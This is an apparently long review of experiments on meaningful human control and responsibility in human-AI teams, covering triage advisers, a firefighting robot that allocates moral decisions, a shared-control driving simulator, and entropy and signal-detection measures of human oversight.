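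The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. Astra needed the nurse's approval for each decision, the nurse stepped in only when necessary, or the nurse had no part once Astra was running. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions but differed from those in the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Ratings of Astra barely changed. Lawyers and scholars consider it important whether a person must approve each decision or only watches over the system, but this made little difference to participants.

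The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and Astra did not change significantly. The paper describes this as blame moving up the chain of decisions, but ratings of the nurse did not fall, so it would be more accurate to say that participants blamed additional people. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

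The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so it cannot show which of them mattered to participants. Its version of tracing also requires only that someone understand the system, not that this person understand their own responsibility. The result for the nurse still matters, because a nurse whose system does not respond to the relevant moral reasons, and which nobody properly understands, has much less control than one with a well-designed system, yet participants blamed the nurse about as much in both cases. They did notice the bad design, since they blamed the board for it.

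People in the crumple zone may even agree with the verdict. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people, who read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake in handling loans. The stories did not reveal which member was at fault. In the fourth study, participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the person in question:

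| Whose responsibility participants rated | With a human colleague | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, as a member of the team | 45 | 56 |
| That of Jo, a member of the team | 55 | 64 |

People judged themselves more leniently than Jo, but in both cases they put about ten points more on the human when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this largely to perceived autonomy, arguing that people think an AI is less free to choose and so hold the human more responsible. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half the effect.

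Nyilasy and colleagues' view that participants had no good reason to divide responsibility unequally seems too strong. Someone who reads that an employee works with an AI system may reasonably assume that the employee has the final say, as is usual in a bank. But people who bring this assumption about typical workplaces to their own job could feel responsible for decisions on which they had no effect.

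### How much did the person add?

To find out whether feelings of responsibility are accurate, researchers need a separate measure of influence. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose one based on information theory. It asks how uncertain the person's choice remains once one knows what the machine recommended. Let X be the person's choice and Y the machine's recommendation. The person's share is then

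share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains when the recommendation is known. If a physician always does what the adviser recommends, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the physician's choices have nothing to do with the recommendations, the share is 1.

Intermediate values of the physician's share are not simply the proportion of times the physician disagrees with the adviser. Suppose the adviser recommends the older and the younger patient equally often, and the physician follows it nine times out of ten whichever it recommends. The physician disagrees 10 per cent of the time, but H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the physician's share is about 47 per cent.

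Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who sorted simulated factory products into intact and defective ones. The students judged the length of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed a classification system's output. Some students had an easy version of the task, which they could judge accurately by themselves, and others had a hard version. Each student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate system.

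| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Share with the best use of the system | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The students in the second row, who were bad at the task and had a good system, kept almost half of the influence when they should have left nearly all of it to the system. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. In a hospital, the same habit could lead to deaths if the question was purely factual, such as which patient is more likely to survive.

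The students' own ratings of how much they had contributed agreed fairly well with the model's predictions. This is the best evidence in favour of questionnaires, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each student made 100 decisions with each system and learned after every one whether it was correct. A physician who gives a bed to one patient rarely finds out what would have happened if the other had received it, and has much less information for judging whose contribution mattered.

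The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of moral control. A physician who ignores the adviser and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent, although their values don't affect the choice. A physician who thinks hard about every patient and reaches the adviser's conclusion each time has a share of 0. The measure counts only what the person adds to the machine's recommendation, so it can't distinguish independent agreement from obedience.

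One way round the second problem is to record what people think before they see the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone task decided whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. They then received feedback from an AI agent, not knowing that it was random, and could repeat or reverse their decision before choosing whether to fire a missile. A reversal shows that the agent influenced the participant, whatever the participant says afterwards. Recording first opinions would also give credit to a physician who had already chosen the same patient as the adviser. But asking for a first opinion changes the task, because people might not otherwise have formed one.

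### What only the person can report

Questionnaires are more useful for the tracing condition, because it depends partly on what people believe about their own responsibility. A nurse who says, "I thought the IT department was responsible for the rankings," does not meet it, even if the override button works well. If everyone involved gives a similar answer, the system fails the condition. Researchers would struggle to learn this from the team's decisions, which might be the same whether or not the system met the condition.

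Agreement is much weaker evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commanders, who overestimated their weapon, would score highly on a responsibility scale and still fail the condition. Faas and colleagues asked participants whether they understood why the drone had crashed, which measures how well people think they understand. A better question would have a checkable answer. For example, a researcher could show a physician several new pairs of patients and ask which patient in each pair the adviser will recommend, and when its recommendation should not be trusted.

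Devitt (2022) suggests a more thorough approach for the military, which adds questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview technique for studying how people made a particular decision. She wants to find operators who have become detached from their role, as well as those who feel too responsible for systems they only partly control and may suffer psychological harm as a result. For the second group, a high score on felt responsibility indicates a risk of this harm.

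Low scores can also matter for behaviour. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, and those who involved it gave less. The correlation does not show that shifting responsibility made anyone less generous. Still, a hospital would want to know if its physicians had begun to think of the AI adviser as the one who decides.

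The timing of the question also matters, because after a death people know the outcome and have reasons to defend themselves or feel guilty. Before using the system with patients, a hospital could ask the nurse, the IT staff and the board who will answer for the system's mistakes. If each names one of the others, the hospital still has time to resolve the disagreement.

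## Does the power to intervene show moral control?

Researchers can give people the power to overrule a machine and record how they use it, instead of asking whether they feel in control. Overrides are attractive evidence because a computer can log them, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. But overrides are also ambiguous. A physician who never overrides an AI adviser may have set it up so well that she has no reason to, or she may have stopped reading the files.

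### A robot that chooses who decides

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people recruited from a university and the researchers' personal contacts searched a simulated burning building with a robot modelled on one that the Rotterdam fire brigade uses. They saw a simple map of 14 offices on a laptop and had 15 minutes to rescue everyone. Each team faced four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching or concentrate on the fire, whether to put out a fire before evacuating a mildly injured victim, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured.

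The robot either made these decisions itself or handed them to the participant, depending on how morally sensitive it predicted the situation to be on a scale from 0 to 6. To make the predictions possible, Verhagen and colleagues asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most. They then had 54 people rate situations in which these features varied, and fitted a linear regression for each kind of decision. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the predicted sensitivity M was

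M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 30 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 1.50 = 4.97. With a temperature below the threshold, it would be 3.06.

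The same 54 people also rated how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision. In a further regression, comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2, which Verhagen and colleagues treated as the appropriate point for handing a decision to a person. They then built two robots with thresholds deliberately set away from this point. The less autonomous robot handed over every decision above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. At a sensitivity of 4.97, the less autonomous robot would ask the participant whether to send the firefighters in, while the more autonomous one would decide itself.

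Every participant worked with both robots and could take a decision away from the robot or give one back at any time. All of them saw the options, who would decide, and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, and a third saw possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

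### The lowest of five numbers

Verhagen and colleagues measured meaningful human control with a composite score:

score = min(a, b, c, d, e)

Each component runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling:

- a is experienced control, from seven questionnaire items on matters such as time pressure and discomfort with one's own decisions;
- b is awareness of the situation, the share of correct answers to questions about the fire during pauses in the game;
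- c is understanding of the robot, the share of correct answers to questions about what it had done and would do;
- d is interaction, the share of decisions in which the participant intervened, or held back, correctly;
- e is felt moral responsibility, from two questionnaire items.

Suppose a participant averages 4 on the five-point control scale, which rescales to 0.75. She answers six of eight questions about the fire correctly (0.75) and four of eight about the robot (0.50). She handles eight of ten decisions correctly (0.80) and averages 5.5 on the seven-point responsibility scale (0.75). Her overall score is the lowest of these five values, 0.50, rather than their average, 0.71.

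The score is the minimum because a strength in one area shouldn't make up for a failure in another. Someone who understands the robot perfectly but can't stop it is not in control. But if this participant had handled only five of the ten decisions correctly, her score would still have been 0.50.

On average, participants scored 0.51 with the less autonomous robot and 0.47 with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The explanations had no detectable effect on the score, but participants who saw possible consequences took over more decisions. With the more autonomous robot, these participants took over more often as the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1. In the other two groups the rate stayed flat, even though everyone could see the sensitivity figure on the screen.

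This pattern is the experiment's best evidence of anything like moral control. If people step in more when the moral stakes are higher, they are responding to moral features of the case, which a count of overrides alone can't show. But the evidence is limited, because the overall association between explanations and behaviour was weak, and participants might have decided differently if given a different list of consequences.

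The less autonomous robot handed participants 71 per cent of the decisions and the more autonomous one 19 per cent, but only 38 of the 72 participants (53 per cent) noticed a difference. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having more autonomous machines. Participants also agreed more with the less autonomous robot's choices about who should decide, which supports this conclusion, but the preferences of 22 people are weak evidence for it. It is more worrying that nearly half the participants did not notice the difference, because people who don't notice that a machine is making most of the moral decisions are unlikely to object.

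### Whose idea of a correct intervention?

Component d depends on the 4.2 threshold. With the more autonomous robot, participants were scored as right to take over decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 and wrong to take over anything less sensitive. Someone who took over a decision at 4.0 because they think no robot should ever decide whether to send people into a fire would therefore lose marks. So would someone who left the robot a decision at 4.5 because they think it judges more fairly than a frightened person. Both would be acting on their own values, but their marks depend on agreement with a standard drawn from a crowd's average comfort. This makes the component closer to a measure of normative control than of moral control.

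Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is subjective and that there is no ground truth for when a robot should hand over a decision. They expect changing the threshold would hardly affect their results, because they used it only for this component. They may be right about the averages, but a threshold from a different crowd would be no better evidence of what a particular participant values.

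A crowd's view can leave out distinctions that may matter to an individual participant. In the regression for the choice between searching and firefighting, one victim in the building adds 4.63 to the predicted sensitivity, and several victims add 4.65. The robots therefore treat the two cases almost identically, though a participant might reasonably want a say when ten lives are at stake and be content to leave the robot in charge when there is only one.

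The scoring also favours the less autonomous robot. That robot hands over every decision above 3.5, and the rules count any further takeover as a mistake, so a participant who never touches the override buttons gets full marks for interaction. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant would miss every decision between 4.2 and 5.0. Interaction was the lowest component in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and in only 1 per cent with the other. Experienced control, by contrast, was more often the lowest component with the less autonomous robot, which kept people busier. Even so, part of the finding that people had more control over the less autonomous robot follows from the definition of a correct intervention.

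On average, participants took over only 27 per cent of the decisions that, by this standard, they should have taken from the more autonomous robot. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to act on their responsibility, which may be true of some. But the researchers also interviewed 22 participants, and those who explained why they had not intervened mostly said that they trusted the robots and found them competent, predictable and ethical. These participants may have made a considered choice not to intervene.

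An override in this experiment changed who made the decision, but not necessarily the decision itself. One participant took over because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". The override put that moral view into effect, but the participant may then have made the same decision the robot would have made, and the score would not show this. To find out whether participants' values affected the victims, a researcher would have to compare participants' decisions with those the robot would have made. Participants also never faced the worst outcome, because firefighters in the simulation always turned back when conditions were too dangerous.

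### What the single score hides

Understanding of the robot was the lowest-scoring component in 39 per cent of cases, more often than any other. Some of the questions used to measure it asked participants to recall in which office the robot had found a particular victim. Someone who forgot which room a mildly injured man was in may still have judged well whether to rescue him, but forgetting the room could determine their whole score.

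Experts had warned about this problem before the experiment. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, describes a discussion with five specialists in meaningful human control. One objected that combining the individual scores into a final one removes information, and the others agreed.

The thesis illustrates the objection with two operators. The overloaded operator scores 3 for control, 3 for involvement, 4 for understanding the robot, 0 for interacting with it and 4 for understanding their own responsibility. The inexperienced operator scores 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 on the same measures. Ranking them by their lowest score puts the inexperienced operator ahead, with 2 against 0. But the overloaded operator has only one problem, which a robot that sends fewer messages might solve, while the inexperienced operator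 is weak in three areas.

The experts also thought it matters why someone fails to intervene. Suppose the robot misjudges a morally sensitive situation and the operator doesn't notice. One expert said the operator is strictly speaking in control, with both the ability and the authority to step in, but that this doesn't make the control meaningful. Another said the responsibility might lie with the designer if the operator had no way of noticing. Verhagen therefore recommends asking operators afterwards why they missed an intervention. It would also help to ask why they made the interventions they did.

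In the experiment, explaining the potential consequences of decisions led people to take over more often but did not raise their control scores, and nobody tested whether their decisions were better. This supports a weaker claim than one of the thesis's closing messages, which is that responsible teamwork requires agents to explain those consequences.

### Steering against the car

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) examined drivers' behaviour and feelings separately and looked for connections between them. They had 24 people overtake traffic on a country road in a driving simulator. The car kept its own speed and helped to steer. In each automated trial it also headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would have crashed if the driver had done nothing.

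Each driver tried two ways of dividing control with the car. In haptic shared control, the driver and the car could apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, pushing the wheel firmly enough gave the driver full control of the steering, and the car gradually took over again once the driver had eased off for a second. After every trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

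George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. This result is strong enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for running 15 tests.

The number of takeovers was unrelated to any of the ratings, including how responsible drivers felt. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's swerve felt more in control. Drivers reacted faster under haptic shared control than under the other way of steering, yet seemed to feel more in control, which fits badly with the possible explanation that feeling in control made them complacent. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. If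 the correlation between slow reactions and feeling in control is real, a driver could feel most in control after nearly hitting someone, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for 15 tests, so it may be due to chance.

The car followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to the driver. Drivers felt understood when the path happened to suit them, so their ratings are not evidence that the car tracked their reasons.

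George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the sample was small and consisted mostly of young people from one university. The study also could not show whose moral judgement drivers were acting on, although it could measure how well they intervened. The researchers had told drivers to avoid collisions and to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and hardly anyone would want to hit a motorcyclist, so swerving away followed from the instructions and the law as well as from the driver's own values.

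### Telling good advice from bad

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which requires the power to do something about it. Signal detection theory applies to monitoring. It offers a way to tell whether someone who often overrides a machine is good at spotting its mistakes or just distrusts machines.

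Suppose a physician reviews an adviser's recommendations, some of which are wrong. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and F the share of right ones that she overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means the physician is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to override, and a negative c means she is quick to override. The table compares three physicians who each see 100 wrong and 100 right recommendations.

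| Physician | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct responses | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to override | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reluctant to override | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Overrides nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

The quick and the reluctant physician are equally accurate and equally good at telling right from wrong recommendations. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of AI advice usually measure accuracy or agreement with the AI, and so miss this difference.

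The physician who overrides nearly everything catches as many wrong recommendations as the quick physician does, but can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones at all. This is a problem for the view, expressed by two of Verhagen's experts, that missed interventions matter for meaningful human control while needless ones hardly do. In the fire simulation, a needless takeover did little harm because the participant could still choose what the robot would have chosen. But when a physician has two patients and one bed, overriding a right recommendation gives the bed to the wrong patient.

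A physician's bias can also express her values. How readily she should override depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong. If she considers a missed error and a needless override equally bad, she should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. With a sensitivity of 1.81, she would then catch about 38 per cent of the wrong recommendations. If she considers a missed error nine times as bad as a needless override, she should override whenever the evidence points even slightly to an error, and would catch about 82 per cent. Her ability is the same in both cases, so a low rate of intervention can come from a moral view about which mistakes are worse.

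All of this assumes that someone knows which recommendations are wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts refusing or cancelling an action as a false alarm if no written rule forbids the action, and advises raising the matter with the person whose decision it is. That is sensible for testing an employee who has no authority to change the rules. But in triage, a physician would lose marks for overriding a recommendation that she thinks is unjust but that complies with the guideline.

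A similar question arises in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a hypothetical system for choosing job candidates whose maker sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. The paper asks whether the person overseeing the system at another company would be bound by the maker's idea of fairness. If so, she would seem to make a mistake whenever she acted on a stricter one.

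For moral control, a researcher could instead count a recommendation as wrong when it conflicts with the physician's own values. A high d′ would then show that she notices such recommendations and stops them. This would be much better evidence than a count of overrides, but it requires a trustworthy record of her values and enough cases in which they conflict with the guideline. Such cases may be scarce. If she would reject only three recommendations and overrides all three, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a half to the count and one to the total, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.875, but three cases are still weak evidence.

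Even when the standard is clear, people do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed, with some operators identifying errors and others missing them because they rely too heavily on the system.

### Authority without influence

Noticing a mistake is not enough for moral control if the person's response makes little difference. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes a person's role, the duties they must answer for, from their causal responsibility, which is how much they contribute to outcomes. An operator may have the authority to override every decision and still have little effect on what happens.

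Under Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, which they later tested on students sorting factory products, the physician who follows her adviser nine times out of ten has a share of about 47 per cent. If she overrides only one recommendation in a hundred, her share falls to about 8 per cent. They calculated that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, and concluded that general policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading.

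An earlier model bases a person's responsibility on how many other things would have had to change before that person's action made the difference. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a committee of three votes two to one for a patient, either member of the majority could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. When the vote is unanimous, one other member would have had to switch first, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Douer and Meyer rejected this model for their purpose because it deals with one past event at a time, while a designer needs to know how much people will contribute on average.

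The 2018 model's developers described it as a first step, and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calls its own demonstration of the model a proof of concept. The model also assumes that people and machines behave in a stable way, which is doubtful for a physician who is still learning when to trust a new adviser.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) return to single events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. An average over many decisions is of little use for judging whether people deserve to lose their jobs over one ignored warning, so Douer and Meyer propose two further measures.

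One measure estimates how much the person's own information contributed to their view of the facts. Suppose a physician starts out thinking that a patient has an even chance of surviving. Her examination alone would raise this to 80 per cent, and the adviser's data alone would lower it to 40 per cent. If the two sources are independent, together they imply about 73 per cent. Her share is

share = D(both, adviser only) / [D(both, adviser only) + D(both, physician only)]

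where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. In this case her share is about 80 per cent, because the combined estimate is much closer to her own than to the adviser's. But this is a share in a factual estimate. Two physicians could have the same share and the same estimate, and still disagree about who should get the bed.

The other measure concerns the choice itself, and asks how reasonable it was given what the person knew:

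reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

U is the expected utility of an option, a number for how good it is likely to be. Suppose a physician's values give the older patient a utility of 3 and the younger one a utility of 2. Choosing the older patient then scores 1, which means fully reasonable, and choosing the younger one scores about 0.37. For a colleague with the opposite priorities, the scores are reversed. The scores also depend on the scale of the utilities. Doubling all of them lowers 0.37 to about 0.14 without changing anyone's priorities.

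Douer and Meyer intend U to represent the person's own view of costs and benefits. An inquiry might well use the hospital's view instead, and the score would then measure how well the physician complied with hospital policy. Even if U represents her own view, a high score shows only that her choice fitted her values, and she could have got it by approving a recommendation she never read.

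## What happened when moral control was measured directly?

A count of overrides can't show whether a physician's values affected who got the bed unless someone has also recorded those values. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tried to do this in simulated triage. They asked participants what they valued, had them sort patients with different kinds of AI agent, and compared the decisions with the answers. The resulting scores were close to zero, even in a round where the agent made every decision using the participant's stated values.

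### Seven professionals and three agents

The group's team designs predate its experiment. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) had described moral decision-making as work that people and machines can divide, in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Part of that work is value elicitation, which makes a person's values explicit and transfers them to an agent, once or repeatedly. They doubted that anyone would soon build an agent able to make proper moral decisions alone in any situation. The triage studies still included an agent that decides everything by itself, because people are sometimes too slow or out of contact.

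Seven health professionals tried out the designs in November 2020, in the interview study that van der Waa and colleagues published the next year. Working alone, each first assigned 16 simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. They then assigned 16 more with each of three agents, thinking aloud as they worked. One agent only gave advice. Another divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could change the division. The third made every decision based on values the professional had stated in a questionnaire. The professional could watch it and ask for explanations but could not stop it.

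The two agents that made decisions scored each patient. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1. Four social factors (age, profession, gender and whether the patient had children) could each add or subtract a quarter of a point, depending on the professional's answers. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. So a patient with average symptoms could get an intensive-care bed if two factors counted in their favour and the professional had no preference about the others.

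The professionals liked the adviser best, mainly because they still made every decision. All of them judged that the decisions they made with it fitted their own moral values and the guidelines. Its advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had sorted the same patients with no limit on beds. But many of the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". When the advice differed from their own view, they took this as a sign that they should change their decision.

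A professional who gave up their own view because of ten strangers could therefore still say afterwards that the decision fitted their values. The agent's reasons probably didn't persuade them, since they hardly read its explanations, which they said took too long under time pressure.

The agent that worked alone made all seven participants uncomfortable. Two said it kept to their answers, and three said they understood its reasoning, but one added that they didn't always agree with its decisions. None felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, and they did not feel responsible for what the agent decided. If an agent correctly applies someone's stated values and that person still rejects the result, the stated values are probably incomplete.

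The professionals all used the agents in the same order, with the one that worked alone last. They therefore lost the power to intervene just after having it, which may have made the loss feel worse. Van der Waa and colleagues meant the study as a first exploration, and its only measure of fit with personal values was what the professionals said.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues in February 2021 added a direct measure of moral control. At the time, many people in the Netherlands feared "code black", a shortage so severe that hospitals could no longer treat everyone as usual. The *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG, 2020), a national guideline, set out who should get an intensive-care bed in that situation. In January, the Dutch minister for medical care wrote to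 parliament that the government and care organisations were trying to prevent code black (Minister voor Medische Zorg, 2021). It never happened, but Van den Bosch and colleagues assumed that the heated public debate helped participants take the task seriously.

The 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old and well educated, and none worked in or studied medicine. Each played a physician with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited room for treatment at home. A card for each patient showed a photo, a short story, the severity of the symptoms, and the patient's fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Patients arrived at irregular intervals, and those who waited could get worse or die. The researchers told participants to follow a simplified version of the national guideline as closely as possible, and to use their own judgment when it gave too little help.

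Every participant did one round alone and then three rounds with an agent, in random order.

| Round | What the agent did | Did it have the participant's values? |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | There was no agent | – |
| Advice | Showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a decision | No |
| Divided work | Sorted some patients and handed others back | Yes |
| Pre-instructed agent | Sorted all 16 patients by itself | Yes |

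In the divided round, the agent handed back patients whose scores were within half a point of each other. If full beds forced it to give a patient less care than it otherwise would have, it alerted the participant, who could take over that patient. This let the participant handle many of the hard cases and left more of the routine ones to the agent.

Participants stated their values after the round they did alone, when they had some idea of how the task worked. They said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should each count when intensive-care beds were scarce. If they said yes to a factor, they also chose a direction, for example whether people under 60 should be more or less eligible than people over 60. Software turned these answers, at most eight per person, directly into a set of rules for that participant's agent.

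Van den Bosch and colleagues scored each component of control separately. For subjective control, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt time pressure when making my choices", on a five-point scale. Participants also reviewed four of their patients, chosen at random, and said how satisfied they were with the decisions.

The score for normative control was the proportion of the team's decisions that complied with the guideline. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged, for each of the 64 patient cards, which of the three options (intensive care, the ward or home) would comply.

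For moral control, each decision scored +1 if it was consistent with the participant's values, −1 if it was inconsistent and 0 if it was unrelated. If a participant thinks married patients should have priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scores +1, sending them to the ward scores 0, and sending them home scores −1. The participant's result for a round is the average over its 16 patients, so five consistent decisions, three inconsistent ones and eight unrelated ones would give (5 − 3)/16, or about 0.13.

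The researchers also measured moral load, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated four statements about how responsible they felt for the patients, how often the guidelines were inconclusive, and how reluctant or uncomfortable they were about their choices.

### More compliance, but no more felt control

Over the experiment, 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guideline. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients and second highest when the agent gave advice. It was lowest when participants worked alone, though not significantly lower than with the pre-instructed agent. Advice and divided work also led to the most survivors, according to the simulation's simple model of health.

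Full compliance was often impossible, so the figure of 54 per cent may not be as poor as it sounds. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. Suppose the nurse decided that only intensive care would comply with the guideline for six patients in a round. With three beds, and none coming free, at least three decisions would break the guideline, so the best possible score would be 13 out of 16, or 81 per cent. It is hard to tell how well anyone did without knowing this maximum for each round.

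The score can also penalise good judgement. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse who might arrive later. This breaks the guideline for one patient in the hope of complying better overall. They write in their discussion that many participants did this, but later concede that the design can't show whether anyone used this strategy or whether it worked. If some did, they lost marks for normative control even though they were thinking carefully about the guideline's purpose.

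Comparisons between the rounds have other problems. Everyone worked alone first, so participants may have complied better in later rounds because they had practised. Each team design also had its own set of 16 patients. The researchers made the sets similar, but they can't rule out that the patients in the divided round were easier to place within the guideline.

Participants made no decisions in the round with the pre-instructed agent, so its compliance figure mostly reflects how well van den Bosch and colleagues' formula matched the nurse's opinion. They attribute the lower compliance to the participant's lack of any opportunity to influence the decisions. But a better formula might have matched the nurse's opinion for nearly every patient without giving the participant any more control.

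Participants' ratings of felt control and their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between the rounds. Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants could exercise more control when they received advice or divided the work. The control questionnaire doesn't support this claim, so any support has to come from guideline compliance and other impressions of the task.

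Moral load did differ, with participants reporting less of it with the pre-instructed agent than in any other round. They also liked that round least and found it the least believable, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. The lower load could mean that an agent relieves people of a burden, which a tired physician might welcome, or that participants stopped caring about the outcome.

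The questionnaire can't distinguish between these possibilities. Three of its four statements on moral load, such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices", are about choices the participant made. People who made no choices during the round could hardly agree with them. A physician locked out of the ward would also report a low moral load, however upset they were about the patients.

In their 2021 study, Van der Waa and colleagues used eight statements to start conversations about experienced control. Van den Bosch and colleagues reused the statements in the experiment with small changes of wording, counting four as moral load and the other four as subjective control. A low rating for "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" would have prompted a question about control in the 2021 study, but in the experiment it lowers a participant's moral load score and doesn't affect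 their control score. The finding on whether the pre-instructed agent changed people's experience of control therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted the statements.

### No trace of anyone's values

The scores for moral control were all close to zero on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Round | Average fit with the participant's values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.02 | 0.55 |
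| Advice | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Divided work | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Pre-instructed agent | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The overall average did not differ significantly from zero, and the rounds did not differ significantly from one another. Van den Bosch and colleagues wrote that this "demonstrates that the measured personal moral values do not influence triage decisions".

The researchers consider it possible that participants had no moral beliefs about whether age, gender, marital status or profession should affect triage, or that a card with a photo and a few facts did not stir the feelings that make people apply their values. But they favour the explanation that their method of finding out what people valued was too shallow. They only asked, which probably did not make participants reflect, and they now suggest using dialogue or immersive situations instead.

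People in general probably do have beliefs about these factors. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* (Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues, 2024) reported open discrimination and favouritism towards people's own group among 2,296 lay people who were given hypothetical triage cases during the pandemic. But the 21 Dutch participants may have been unusual, and Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report how many of them expressed a preference on each factor. If most said that none of the four should count, there was little for the score to detect.

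Blaming the value questions also overlooks the instructions. Participants had to follow the guideline wherever it gave an answer and could use their own values only where it did not. Suppose the guideline gave no answer for three patients in a round, the participant followed their own values each time, and the other 13 decisions averaged out to zero. The participant's score would be 3/16, or about 0.19. With 21 people and the spread the researchers found in the round alone, an average of that size would be only about one and a half standard errors above zero. So the experiment would probably have missed the effect even if participants had used their values exactly as instructed.

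Each decision also affected the options for the next one. A participant who gives the last intensive-care bed to a married man can't give it to the married woman who arrives a minute later. She goes to the ward, and the decision scores 0. If the ward is also full, she goes home and the decision scores −1, although the participant's view of marriage hasn't changed. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise that this made circumstances unequal, and describe it as a conflict between a natural task and a controlled experiment.

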